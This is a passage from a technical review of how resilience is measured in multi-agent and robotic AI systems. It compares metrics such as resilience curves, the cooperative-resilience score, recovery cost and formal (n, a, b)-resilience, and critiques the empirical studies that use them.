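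The curve of a real disruption need not be a triangle. In the 2025 AWS outage, the database had no address for more than two and a half hours before it could begin to recover, so its curve had a long flat bottom. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that very few studies have compared the theoretical shapes with recorded disruptions. The curve also depends on what it measures. A curve for the AWS database would show full recovery many hours before a curve for starting new servers.

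### A score for cooperating agents

In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) designed a four-stage score for groups facing a disruption that threatens their shared welfare. They tested it in a simulated orchard where agents pick apples. Apples grow back more readily when more remain on a tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good.

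In the first stage, the researcher chooses variables that describe the group's well-being and records each one with and without the disruption. For the orchard, these are the apples left per agent, the trees left per agent, how equally the agents share the apples, and how long they go hungry. Each variable must be defined so that a higher value is better.

The reference curve comes from undisturbed runs and need not be ideal or even flat. Suppose 60 apples normally dwindle to 30 by the end of a run, but only 24 are left at the end of a disrupted run. The group has 60% fewer apples than it started with, but only 20% fewer than in an undisturbed run, and only this 20% loss is due to the disruption.

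The second stage gives each variable a score for each shock. It uses three times: tᵢ, when the shock strikes; t_f, when performance is lowest; and t_r, by which the system should have settled. The decline lasts Δt_f = t_f − tᵢ and the recovery lasts Δt_r = t_r − t_f. The failure profile F is the area under the performance curve during the decline, divided by the area under the reference curve over the same period. The recovery profile G is the same ratio for the recovery. The score, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took from a 2014 article by Bilal Ayyub, is

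J = (tᵢ + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

A score of 1 means the shock made no difference. A score above 1 means the group did better than in the undisturbed run.

For the warehouse fleet, tᵢ = 10, Δt_f = 2 and Δt_r = 8. The rate averages 70% of normal during both the decline and the recovery, so F and G are both 0.7, and

J = (10 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 8) / (10 + 2 + 8) = 17/20 = 0.85

The number comes out very differently if the shock or the end of the measurement moves:

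| Response | Shock | End of measurement | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 40 within 2 minutes, back at 100 after 10 | Minute 10 | Minute 20 | 0.85 |
| The same | Minute 90 | Minute 100 | 0.97 |
| The same | Minute 10 | Minute 100 | 0.97 |
| Drops to 70 and never recovers | Minute 10 | Minute 20 | 0.85 |
| Drops to 70 and never recovers | Minute 10 | Minute 100 | 0.73 |

With a flat reference, J is the average performance from time zero to t_r, as a share of normal, with every minute before the shock counted as perfect. It is another form of the resilience triangle, since 0.85 = 1 − 300 / (100 × 20), where 300 is the lost area. Dividing the time into a decline and a recovery does not change the result. If measurement ends too early, a fleet that later recovers fully can score the same as one that never does.

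Crediting a system for the time before the shock makes sense for measuring how much good service it has given since it was built. A bridge that an earthquake damages after ninety years has given more service than one damaged after ten. But the credit doesn't reflect how the agents respond to the shock. Without tᵢ in the formula, the fleet scores 0.7 no matter when the shock strikes.

### Shocks in sequence

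The third stage combines the scores for successive shocks. For two shocks with scores J₁ and J₂, the result is

((J₁ + J₂)/2) × (1 + J₂ − J₁)

A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets a combined score of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is higher than either original score. A group that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is lower than either. With more than two shocks, the rule combines neighbouring pairs of scores, then combines the results in the same way until one number remains. Any result above 1 counts as 1, and any result below 0 counts as 0.

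Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues want the order to matter because their definition of resilience includes learning from disruptions. But the second score can also be higher because the second shock was milder, and the rule doesn't adjust for that.

The credit for quiet time causes another problem. If tᵢ counts from the start of the run, a fleet that responds identically to shocks at minutes 10 and 90 scores 0.85 and 0.97. The rule treats the difference as improvement and returns 0.91 × 1.12 = 1.02, which it caps at 1. The fleet lost 5 boxes each time and did not improve, yet it gets the same score as a fleet that was never disturbed. If tᵢ counts from the start of a separate window around each shock, the distortion depends on how much quiet time each window includes. In one of the orchard tests, agents scored higher after three shocks than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute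 this to the agents' growing tolerance, but the arithmetic might produce the same pattern even if tolerance did not grow.

The fourth stage combines the variables with a harmonic mean, which gives low values extra weight. If three variables score 0.9 and the fourth 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.6. A group therefore cannot get a high score if it keeps plenty of apples on the trees but one agent eats nearly all of the harvest.

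### The formula in two later papers

Two later papers with several of the same authors print a different formula. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, the failure profile is the integral of performance divided by baseline at each moment:

F = ∫ P(t)/R(t) dt, from the shock to the lowest point

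The recovery profile has the same form. An integral like this grows with the length of the period, and the score then multiplies it by that length again. For the warehouse fleet, F becomes 1.4 and G becomes 5.6, so

J = (10 + 1.4 × 2 + 5.6 × 8) / 20 = 2.88

The printed formula would give an undisturbed fleet a score of 3.9. This is almost certainly a misprint, not an error in the calculations, because *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience* still gives 1 as the score of an undisturbed group, and the averages that *Learning Incentive Structures* lists for its larger orchard are between 0.27 and 0.89.

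Dividing each integral by the length of its period would fix the formula, but the result would still differ from the 2024 version whenever the reference changes over time. If performance matches a reference of 10 for half the period and is 50 against a reference of 100 for the other half, the corrected formula gives the ratio of the areas, 60/110 or 0.55, while the 2024 version gives the average of the ratios, 0.75. Scores from the different papers may therefore not be comparable. Both later papers also take the harmonic mean of the variables' scores directly, with no rule for successive shocks.

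*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience* replaces each group's own baseline with one shared by all groups, because its groups of people and of language models behave differently even when nothing disturbs them. Suppose one group normally keeps 100 apples and falls to 80, while another normally keeps 40 and falls to 38. Measured against their own baselines, they score 0.80 and 0.95, so the group with fewer apples to lose looks more resilient. To calculate the shared baseline for each variable, the paper takes the median over time of each group's average run, and then the median of these four medians.

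With a shared baseline of 70, the two groups would score 1.14 and 0.54. This ranking is more sensible, but the score now combines how well a group normally does with how well it copes with a shock. The shared baseline is also constant, so any normal decline during a run counts as damage.

*Learning Incentive Structures* uses the score to rank recorded runs, then uses the ranking to derive rewards for training new agents. The paper acknowledges that calculating the score requires knowing when the disruption began and the full state of the environment. In the recorded runs, the shock came halfway through, at step 500 of 1,000. A variable that collapsed completely after the shock would still score 0.5 because it gets credit for the steps before it, which weakens the harmonic mean's protection against a single collapse. A high score can also be misleading, since some trained agents did well by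 preserving apples and picking few. The researchers therefore also considered reward when choosing between training methods.

### One curve, one event

Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, raise a more basic objection to scores like these. Most people think of resilience as a capacity to cope with whatever happens, but a single performance curve records how a system coped with one event. In their example, a flood that stays below the top of the dikes does not test the pumps behind them, which are also part of the area's protection.

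Halekotte and colleagues recommend collecting many curves, from disruptions of different kinds and sizes. The alternative is to assess the properties that should make a system resilient, such as the r-robustness of a communication graph (see the fifth section). This can be done before anything fails, but it works only if the designer has identified the right properties.

*A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* summarizes the curves from many simulated failures by averaging the lost service. An average can hide rare catastrophes, since a fleet that loses 1 box in each of 99 runs and 401 in the hundredth has the same average as one that always loses 5. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, describes a definition that avoids this, in which resilience is the probability that both the loss of performance and the time to full recovery stay within acceptable limits.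 This resembles basin stability, which considers only whether the system returns, but adds limits on the depth of the loss and the time to recover.

### Reward from a disturbed start

Agents that learn by trial and error already have a measure of performance, the reward they collect. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines both of its terms by the return, which is the total reward with later rewards counted for less:

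r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ is a little below 1. Robustness is the average return while a disturbance continues, and resilience is the average return from a state that a disturbance has already upset, with no further disturbance. Both averages cover many possible disturbances. As with basin stability, the researcher samples disturbed states, but records the agents' reward instead of whether they return to normal, so nobody has to identify the moment of recovery.

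The measure starts only after the damage, so it leaves out how far and how quickly the group's performance fell. It also has no reference curve, so a fleet whose return drops from 100 to 80 after a shock scores higher than one whose return drops from 60 to 59. The study also reports the undisturbed return, so readers can compare the two.

Discounting helps to distinguish recoveries with equal lost areas, because a fleet that regains half its loss at once scores higher than one that waits and then regains everything. But it also gives slow recoveries almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, the study's default, a reward 100 steps after the shock counts for 37% of an immediate one, and one 500 steps after it counts for less than 1%. A group that needs 500 steps to recover is therefore almost indistinguishable from one that never does, although a run in the study's drone tasks lasts about 1,600 steps.

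### The cost of getting back

A robot can complete its task after a mishap and still waste a great deal of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* measures this waste for agents that do household tasks in a simulated home. Its recovery cost is, in simplified notation,

C = (1/W) × Σ (τ/τ*) × g

The sum runs over every step from the disturbance until the robot is back to acceptable execution. For each step, τ is the time the step took, τ* is the normal time and g is the excess effort. W is the amount of normal work left when the disturbance occurred.

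The excess effort g combines three parts: extra planning and perception, extra movement and retries, and accumulated lost progress and risk. Each part is the amount above normal divided by the normal amount, where "normal" comes from undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same kind of task. Amounts below normal count as zero, so a robot cannot offset wasted movement by planning less. The formula also adjusts each part for how much it usually varies before combining them.

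If a robot needs five steps to recover, each taking twice the normal time with an excess effort of 1.5, the sum is 5 × 2 × 1.5 = 15. Dividing this by the normal work remaining gives 0.5 if 30 units remain and 5 if 3 remain. The same mishap therefore gets a value ten times worse near the end of a task, whereas the cooperative-resilience score improves when a shock comes late. Interpreting either number requires knowing when the shock occurred.

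The measure can distinguish between systems with similar success rates. Two of the ten systems in the study each completed about 56% of their tasks, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Calculating the measure requires detailed logs, a set of undisturbed runs for every stage, and a language model to judge progress. It also works only if the robot returns to acceptable execution, because otherwise the sum has no end point.

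The same paper defines a stress capacity, which is closer to Holling's idea of how large a disturbance a system can absorb. Testers raise the level of stress from 0 to 1 and compare progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety with the minimum acceptable standard for each, using a ratio where 1 just meets the standard. The stress capacity is the highest level of stress at which the average of the lowest few ratios is still at least 1. Because of the averaging, a system with a safety ratio of 0.8 can pass if the next lowest ratio is 1.3.

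### A deadline and a minimum duration

Recovery that lasts only a moment is of little use. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* therefore sets a maximum time to recover, α, and a minimum time, β, for which the recovery must last. It applies these limits separately to what the agents believe and to what they do. For beliefs, the condition is

(¬Eφ) U[0, α] (G[0, β) Eφ)

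Here φ is the new fact, for example that the main aisle is blocked, and Eφ means that every agent knows it. The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "throughout". The formula means that the agents do not all know about the blockage until some moment within α, and then all know about it for at least β. The condition for actions has the same form, with "every agent acts optimally" in place of Eφ, and its time is counted from when the beliefs have recovered.

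Suppose all the robots must learn of the blockage within 5 seconds and remember it for 20. They must then switch to their best routes within another 3 seconds and keep to them for 30. The next shock must come more than 5 + 3 + 30 = 38 seconds after the blockage, or the robots may not have time to meet both conditions. None of the other measures limits how often shocks may come.

Meeting one of the two limits makes it harder to meet the other. A robot that updates its beliefs at the first odd sensor reading recovers quickly but may soon have to revise them again. Waiting for more evidence delays recovery but makes the robot less likely to be wrong, so a short recovery time is not always a good sign.

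The condition is stricter than a performance curve in some ways. If one robot in a hundred still believes that the aisle is clear, the fleet has not recovered. The condition also fails if all the agents know the fact at any time before the lasting recovery begins. But the depth of the loss doesn't matter, so a fleet that slows down and a fleet that stops altogether are equal if they recover at the same time. Checking the condition requires knowing what is true and what is optimal at every moment, which is easier in a simulation than in a warehouse.

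### Recovery as a property that a program can check

All the measures so far can describe a recovery that has already happened, in reality or in a simulation. Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, instead define a kind of resilience that a program can verify in advance. A group is (n, a, b)-resilient if it can reach its goal within a + b units of time despite up to n disruptions, all of which strike in the first a units. The remaining b units are the recovery time. The definition works like a game between the group and an adversary:

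1. The group chooses a plan that reaches the goal in time and never passes through a forbidden state.
2. The adversary applies any disruption from a given list, at any moment in the first a units.
3. The group chooses a new plan from there, which must also withstand the adversary's remaining n − 1 disruptions.

Their running example is a researcher who must reach a conference before its main event, even if flights are delayed or the organisers move the event. For the warehouse, the goal could be to load a lorry that leaves at minute 60 despite one breakdown at any time up to minute 50, which is (1, 50, 10)-resilience. If a breakdown at minute 50 leaves 12 minutes of work, the fleet fails the test, however quickly it would recover from an earlier one. Ban Kirigin and colleagues distinguish resilience from robustness by the new plan in step 3.

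The check becomes harder with each disruption. Even with no disruptions, it is NP-complete, so a program can quickly confirm that a proposed plan works, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a plan quickly. Each disruption adds two more layers to the question, because the check must consider every move by the adversary and determine whether a new plan exists for each. Ban Kirigin and colleagues have automated the check for small examples.

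A positive result shows that a good response exists for every listed disruption, but not that the robots will find it in time. The result does not cover unlisted disruptions.

### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The measures differ mostly in what they leave out and in what the researcher must know to calculate them:

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
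| Depth, times and final level, reported separately | The outline of one recovery | The path between those points | Performance and reference curves, and a threshold for recovery |
| Lost area (resilience triangle) | Total loss | Whether the loss was deep or long, and the order of events | Performance and reference curves, and an end point |
| Cooperative-resilience score J | Average loss across several kinds of well-being, and change between shocks | Whether the group recovered, if measurement ends early; the effect of the shock's timing | Runs with and without the shock, the time of the shock and the full state |
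| Return from a disturbed start | Reward after the shock, averaged over many shocks | The fall itself, most of a slow recovery, and comparison with normal | A simulator and a set of disturbed states |
| Recovery cost | Extra time, effort and risk | Runs that never recover | Detailed logs and undisturbed runs for each stage |
| Deadline and minimum duration | Whether recovery is quick enough and lasts | Depth of loss and partial recovery | Knowledge of what is true and optimal at each moment |
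| (n, a, b)-resilience | Whether a timely response exists to every listed disruption | Unlisted disruptions, and whether the agents find the response | A formal model of the system and of the disruptions |

No single measure covers everything, so the sensible choice for most experiments is to publish the two curves and report depth, time and final level separately. Whichever measure researchers choose, they should always state four things:

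- **Reference:** what they compared performance with, and how many undisturbed runs it rests on.
- **Window:** when measurement began and ended.
- **Shock:** what happened, how severe it was, and when and how often it struck.
- **Threshold:** how close to the reference counts as recovered, for how long, and how many runs never got there.

For the warehouse, such a report could read: "One of four robots broke down across the main aisle at minute 10. We compared the fleet's rate with its average over 20 undisturbed runs, from minute 0 to minute 60. The rate fell by up to 60%, returned to within 5% of normal after 9 minutes and 20 seconds, and stayed there until measurement ended."

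## Do agents that withstand disruption also recover from it?

Agents that withstand disruption do not reliably recover from it. The teams that withstand mild shocks best also tend to recover best, but this link weakens as shocks grow. Some teams keep working through constant noise but cannot get back on course from an awkward position, while others can get back on course but fail under constant noise. Few experiments measure both abilities in the same agents, and almost all of those use simulated worlds and shocks that the researchers chose.

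### 82,620 tests of trained teams

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Simin Li and colleagues measured separately how well teams of agents withstand disruption and how well they recover from it. They trained the teams by trial and error on 18 simulated tasks. In six, a pair of robot hands pushes, stacks or catches objects. In another six, drones fly in formation, around obstacles or through an opposing group. Three involve traffic lights or lines of cars, and in the last three, 6 to 38 solar installations jointly keep a power network's voltage within limits.

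They then disturbed the trained teams in 13 ways:

| What goes wrong | Forms it takes | Who it affects | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents perceive | Random noise, errors that mislead as much as possible at each moment, or errors from an attacker trained for the purpose | All agents slightly, or one agent heavily | 6 |
| What agents do | Random actions, the worst available action, or actions from a trained attacker | All agents slightly, or one agent heavily | 6 |
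| The surroundings | The worst result among 50 altered versions of the environment | Everyone | 1 |

Each team faced every kind of disturbance in the two tests described in the last section, a robustness test with the disturbance present throughout and a resilience test that starts from an upset state. With one undisturbed run, this made 27 tests per team. Across 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings and 5 random seeds, that comes to 82,620 tests, which are not independent experiments because many are on the same team. The work took about 230,000 hours of computing, or 26 years on one graphics card.

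One of the 13 kinds, altered environments, is hard to interpret because it includes different collision penalties and run lengths as well as more and larger obstacles. A lower score there may partly reflect the new scoring rules rather than worse behaviour.

### Drones that hold out and drones that get back

Li and colleagues describe two pairs of drones to show that a system can have one of these abilities without the other. In one task, each drone flies to its own fixed target while small misleading errors distort what both perceive. The drones reach the right area but are not robust, because each wrong reading pushes them off position again. They are still resilient, because once the errors stop, they fly to their targets normally from wherever the errors left them.

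In the other task, two drones share a target among obstacles. They still arrive when there are more and larger obstacles, with a few minor collisions. But the resilience test starts them close to the target, in a position they had not met in training. One drone accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and then both struggle to settle. They are robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix prints these two labels the wrong way round.)

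Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to this unfamiliar start, and the later trouble with settling to state aliasing. The policy cannot distinguish what the drones have just observed from a nearly identical, familiar situation that calls for a slightly different response. If so, the remedy may be as simple as starting training runs from more positions. Both cases also come from one environment, which the researchers chose because its behaviour is easy to visualise. The cases show that agents can have one ability without the other, but not how often this happens.

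### Mild shocks and severe ones

Li and colleagues compared the trained variants' ordinary performance (their reward without any disturbance) with their robustness and resilience. When a disturbance did little damage, the variants with the best ordinary performance were generally also the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as the damage increased. The paper's coefficients for this trend, 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, seem to describe how steadily the link weakens rather than how strong it is. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience were also largely unrelated to each other.

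Ordinary performance probably predicts performance under mild disturbances largely because small losses rarely change how teams rank. Suppose that ten teams normally score between 60 and 100 points. If a shock lowers each score by 0 to 4 points, the ranking hardly changes, so ordinary performance predicts performance under the shock almost perfectly. If the shock lowers scores by 0 to 60 points, the ranking depends largely on which teams it hurt most. Training for the best ordinary performance is therefore a sound way to handle small disturbances, but that would be true for almost any group of agents. The result for severe shocks is more informative, because it means that nobody can pick the most resilient team from undisturbed scores.

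The trend was weak for disturbed actions (0.37 for robustness, which could be chance). The figure rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues left out MADDPG, one of their three learning algorithms. They had a reason to exclude it, because it had handled disturbed actions unusually well, but they decided to do so after seeing the results.

### Practice against one disturbance

Li and colleagues found no significant overall difference between three algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. MADDPG's teams coped well when actions went wrong, probably because it adds random noise to its agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when perception went wrong.

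The same pattern holds across all 13 disturbances. Teams that did well under one kind of faulty perception tended to do well under other kinds, and the same was true of faulty actions. Correlations between disturbances to perception, actions and surroundings were significantly lower, for both resilience and robustness. There was a similar divide between small disturbances to every agent and a large disturbance to one. Li and colleagues call these groups of disturbances "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that correlations within groups differ from those between groups, not that the correlations between groups are zero.

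Even so, this matters to anyone who certifies a team, because a warehouse fleet that has practised with slipping wheels may still fail when its cameras are dirty, and a fleet that copes with four slightly faulty cameras may fail when one camera is badly wrong. Li and colleagues say that an earlier training method, M3DDPG, had the second problem. As the first section explained, robustness holds only for a stated set of disturbances, and in these experiments the ability to recover was just as specific.

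### Gains from tuning alone

Before training, researchers choose many settings, such as the size of the neural network and the speed of learning, and usually tune them for ordinary performance. Li and colleagues found that in 9 of the 18 tasks these settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When they picked the best settings for each task, ordinary performance rose by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%.

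The paper measures the effect of changing a single setting as a percentage of the gap between an untrained team and one trained with the default settings. If the combined figures use the same scale, a gain of 60% is large. But where default training barely helps, that gap is small, so even small effects become large percentages. That may be why changing one setting could shift robustness by as much as 1,123% on some tasks.

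The reported gains are probably larger than new tests would show, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings by the same scores they then reported. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good it is. Early stopping, one of the recommended practices, has the same problem. It saves the version of a team with the highest combined score for performance, robustness and resilience during training, so the selection already uses the disturbances in the test. Early stopping improved robustness by 14% on average but resilience by less than 3%.

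In a further, more convincing check, Li and colleagues applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust, without retuning them. Ordinary performance rose by 89%, robustness by 66% and resilience by 83%. The tasks were the same, so this does not show that the settings would suit a new task, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation.

The recommended settings are less well supported. Li and colleagues advise designers to switch off generalised advantage estimation, a common technique for estimating how good an action was, and to use leaky ReLU, a building block of the network. Each change helped on its own, but both appeared slightly harmful when Li and colleagues analysed settings in combination. Letting all agents share one network often hurt every measure when it was the only change, but it helped in traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs.

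### Groups with little to lose

A group can also look resilient because it performs badly to begin with. Leaf and Adams (2022), in *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, tested two algorithms by which a swarm of 100 to 500 robots chooses the best of four sites. Partway through, they removed a quarter or half of the robots. In the hardest layout, where the best site is also the farthest away, the results were:

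| Algorithm | Chose the best site, no robots lost | Chose the best site, robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0–8% of trials | 0–12% |
| Extended, which slows down support for nearby sites | 52–88% | 58–86% |

Neither algorithm did much worse than its own baseline, so both count as highly resilient, although the basic one almost never succeeds. The test was also mild, because removing robots at random leaves the proportion favouring each site about the same. With 50 trials per condition, chance alone can move a success rate near 70% by 13 percentage points in either direction.

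Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, noticed the same problem in their own definition of resilience. They measure the fraction of its original performance that a group keeps when its environment changes by a limited amount, so a group that never does anything could score well. In their tests, every form of collaboration left groups more resilient than a baseline without it. In one form, agents told one another about surprises, as a taxi driver might report a blocked road.

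### Vanishing apples and greedy intruders

Agents in the simulated orchard from the last section also have a conflict of interest, because each gains by eating apples that the group needs for regrowth. In 2024, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared agents trained by trial and error with agents run by GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. In nine scenarios, the researchers removed apples at random in one, two or three shocks, each taking an average of 30%, 50% or 70% of the apples. In three more scenarios, two greedy bots temporarily joined the harvest. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

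The trained agents generally scored higher than the GPT-4 agents when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three scenarios with intruding bots. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents' apple supply began returning towards its usual course, while the trained agents kept harvesting at the same rate as before. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues take this as a sign that the language-model agents adapted to the bots' behaviour.

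It is weak evidence for that. The scores compare each group with its own undisturbed runs, and the GPT-4 agents harvested fast even without intruders, so they may have had less to lose. The time scales also differed. The bots stayed for 25 to 75 steps with the trained agents, but for 5 to 15 rounds with the GPT-4 agents, and within a round they moved only half the time.

The shock made apples vanish but always left at least one on every tree, so only the agents could make recovery impossible, by taking the last one.

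### People and language models in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (December 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without a way to communicate, in nine scenarios. The groups harvested apples from six trees with up to 64 apples. A greedy bot also harvested throughout every run, and the researchers removed apples once, twice or three times. When communication was allowed, people could send ten-second voice messages and the GPT-4 agents could write up to 50 words per turn. People were much better than the GPT-4 agents at leaving the last apple unpicked.

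The human groups scored higher than the GPT-4 groups under every kind of disruption, and their scores stayed high as the shocks became more severe. Communication helped the human groups only a little. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply as the scenarios became harder if the agents couldn't communicate. When they could, their scores stayed high in several intermediate scenarios but still dropped when the shocks were both frequent and severe. Both populations shared apples about equally and ate at similar rates, but people finished with more apples and trees. The researchers think this is probably because people left the last apples alone, while the GPT-4 agents tended to eat them.

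The human groups then played a harder version, which was four times as long (1,000 steps) and had slower regrowth. By the end, the groups had about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees. With communication, every average score was above 0.79, where 1 means no loss against the baseline. The GPT-4 groups did not take part because they had used up the apples before step 250 in the shorter version.

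Neither version can separate withstanding from recovering, because a single score covers both the constant disturbance from the bot and the one-off shocks of the vanishing apples. The order of play also complicates the results, since every group went through the scenarios from mildest to harshest and people were getting better at the game while it got harder. The GPT-4 agents had the same chance to learn, with 20 questions to reflect on after each scenario and a memory that carried over, but gained little from it.

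The samples are also small. The scores are averages of five runs, and the paper's main text does not give the number of participants. The researchers suggest that other language-model agents that plan, reflect and remember may share GPT-4's weaknesses, but they tested no other model.

### Rewards that protect the last apple

If restraint is what makes recovery possible, designers could try to train for it. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (January 2026) describes one way to do so:

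1. Two agents move at random in an orchard with a single tree of 16 apples. The researchers record 500 runs of 1,000 steps, each with a sudden loss of apples halfway.
2. They rank the runs by the cooperative-resilience score from the last section.
3. They fit a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked runs. It uses six features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one.
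4. They train new agents on this reward plus an individual reward for eating apples.

The researchers tried 27 versions of the method and kept one, which they then tested with three shocks per run. One shock was again a loss of apples. The other two, a period of slower regrowth and a period when one agent moved at random, had not been used to choose the version. In 500 test runs of 5,000 steps, the agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of runs. They also ate more apples in total and kept the orchard going longer than all three comparison groups. One agent roamed the orchard while the other stayed near the right-hand edge, so they seldom competed for the same apples.

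Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of random agents and of agents rewarded only for eating. It was not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, a standard method for teams. A larger orchard with four agents and three trees shows how little the score can reveal. The researchers ran each kind of agent 50 times, for up to 2,000 steps:

| Reward in training | Resilience score | Apples eaten | Average length of a run (steps) | Runs in which agents ate the last apple |
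|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward plus eating | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Eating only | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| None (random agents) | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The difference between 0.89 and 0.81 could easily be due to chance. But the agents rewarded only for eating destroyed their orchard in half the runs, four times as often as the others. That rate, shown in the last column, matters more than the score to anyone who depends on the orchard.

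The agents could see the whole orchard, which real agents rarely can. The six features that worked best also came from the researchers' own understanding of the game. Reward functions based on the raw state of the orchard did worse, possibly because 500 runs were too few to learn from.

### Language-model agents that correct themselves

The orchard studies used an old language model, and more recent evidence comes from agents that work alone. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of language-model agents doing office work on a desktop computer or tasks on websites, and checked whether the agents corrected their errors without help. In one recording, an agent looking up flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

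The agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). Corrections were usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but a few took dozens of steps. The lower web rate does not show that recovery is harder on websites, because a different model, GPT-5, did the web tasks. The web recordings also had no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence that an error had been corrected.

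In this setting, withstanding disruption corresponds roughly to making few errors, and recovery to correcting them. The three models that did the desktop tasks rank differently on the two:

| Model | Recorded runs | Errors per run | Errors corrected | Errors left per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

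Kimi K2.5 made the fewest errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected the largest share of its own errors. The gap in correction was wider on tasks where all three models made errors, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 correcting 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 correcting 52.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the most errors and corrected the smallest share, so the two abilities are somewhat related. Newer releases have replaced all three models.

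Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their corrections. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of other types. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy to fix, so an agent that has fixed one will probably fix the next. To show learning, Duan and colleagues would need to compare these cases with later errors of the same type after a failed correction.

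Agents that corrected only some errors finished the task about as often as agents that corrected none. Among the 727 runs with errors, agents finished the task in 60.0% of those where they corrected every error, 18.0% where they corrected some and 20.6% where they corrected none. Easy tasks may account for part of the 60.0%, since their errors are also easier to correct.

Duan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor should wait when an agent is likely to correct itself. They built a program that predicts this from what is known at the moment of the error. Depending on the model, it recognised only 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would never correct. They have not yet tested whether stepping in at the right time improves the results. Their recordings also cover only single agents, so they leave out a risk of waiting in a team, where other agents may build on an error before the agent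 that made it corrects it.

### Household robots under stress

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) compares ten control systems for robots, most of them built on language models, on 400 household tasks in a simulated home. Two of its measures from the last section bear directly on withstanding and recovering: stress capacity, or how much stress a system can take, and recovery cost, or the extra effort of getting back to normal. Five of the ten systems show how differently the two can turn out:

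| System | Tasks completed | Stress capacity (0 to 1, higher is better) | Recovery cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 0.85 | 11.9 |
| SayCan | 57.0% | 0.78 | 38.5 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 0.66 | 57.3 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 0.50 | 6.5 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 0.21 | 19.2 |

CoPAL withstands the most stress and has a low recovery cost. AgentEvolver also has a fairly low recovery cost but gives way under mild stress, and SayCan is the opposite. Across all ten systems, there is practically no rank correlation between high stress capacity and low recovery cost (−0.02, calculated from the published figures). This is surprising because recovery cost is one of the five components of stress capacity, which should make the two measures correlate. But with only ten systems, chance could hide anything short of a strong relationship.

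ReAct's low score may make it look easier to repair than it is. It completed far fewer tasks than CoPAL, and the measure is undefined for a robot that never returns to normal, so the hard cases where it failed could be left out.

The researchers also tried to improve a baseline system, one weakness at a time. Helping the robot diagnose its own failures cut recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but task completion under stress fell from 89% to 82%. Another change stopped the robot from waiting endlessly in difficult situations. It raised completion under stress from 83% to 92%, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. The results table gives no margins of error, and the starting values differ from test to test, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, at least in this system, making the robot withstand more stress raised recovery cost by enough to take seriously.

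The researchers suggest that these profiles come from the control system rather than the language model inside it, because swapping the model changed them little. But all three models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the test gives little evidence about what a much larger model would change.

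## Is resilience more than robustness to a wider range of disturbances?

Resilience is only sometimes more than robustness to a wider range of disturbances. A designer can add any foreseen disturbance to the set that a robust design must handle, and many claims of resilience amount to no more than that. Resilience adds something when nobody foresaw the disturbance, or when no design could meet the original requirements under it.

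### The case against a separate word

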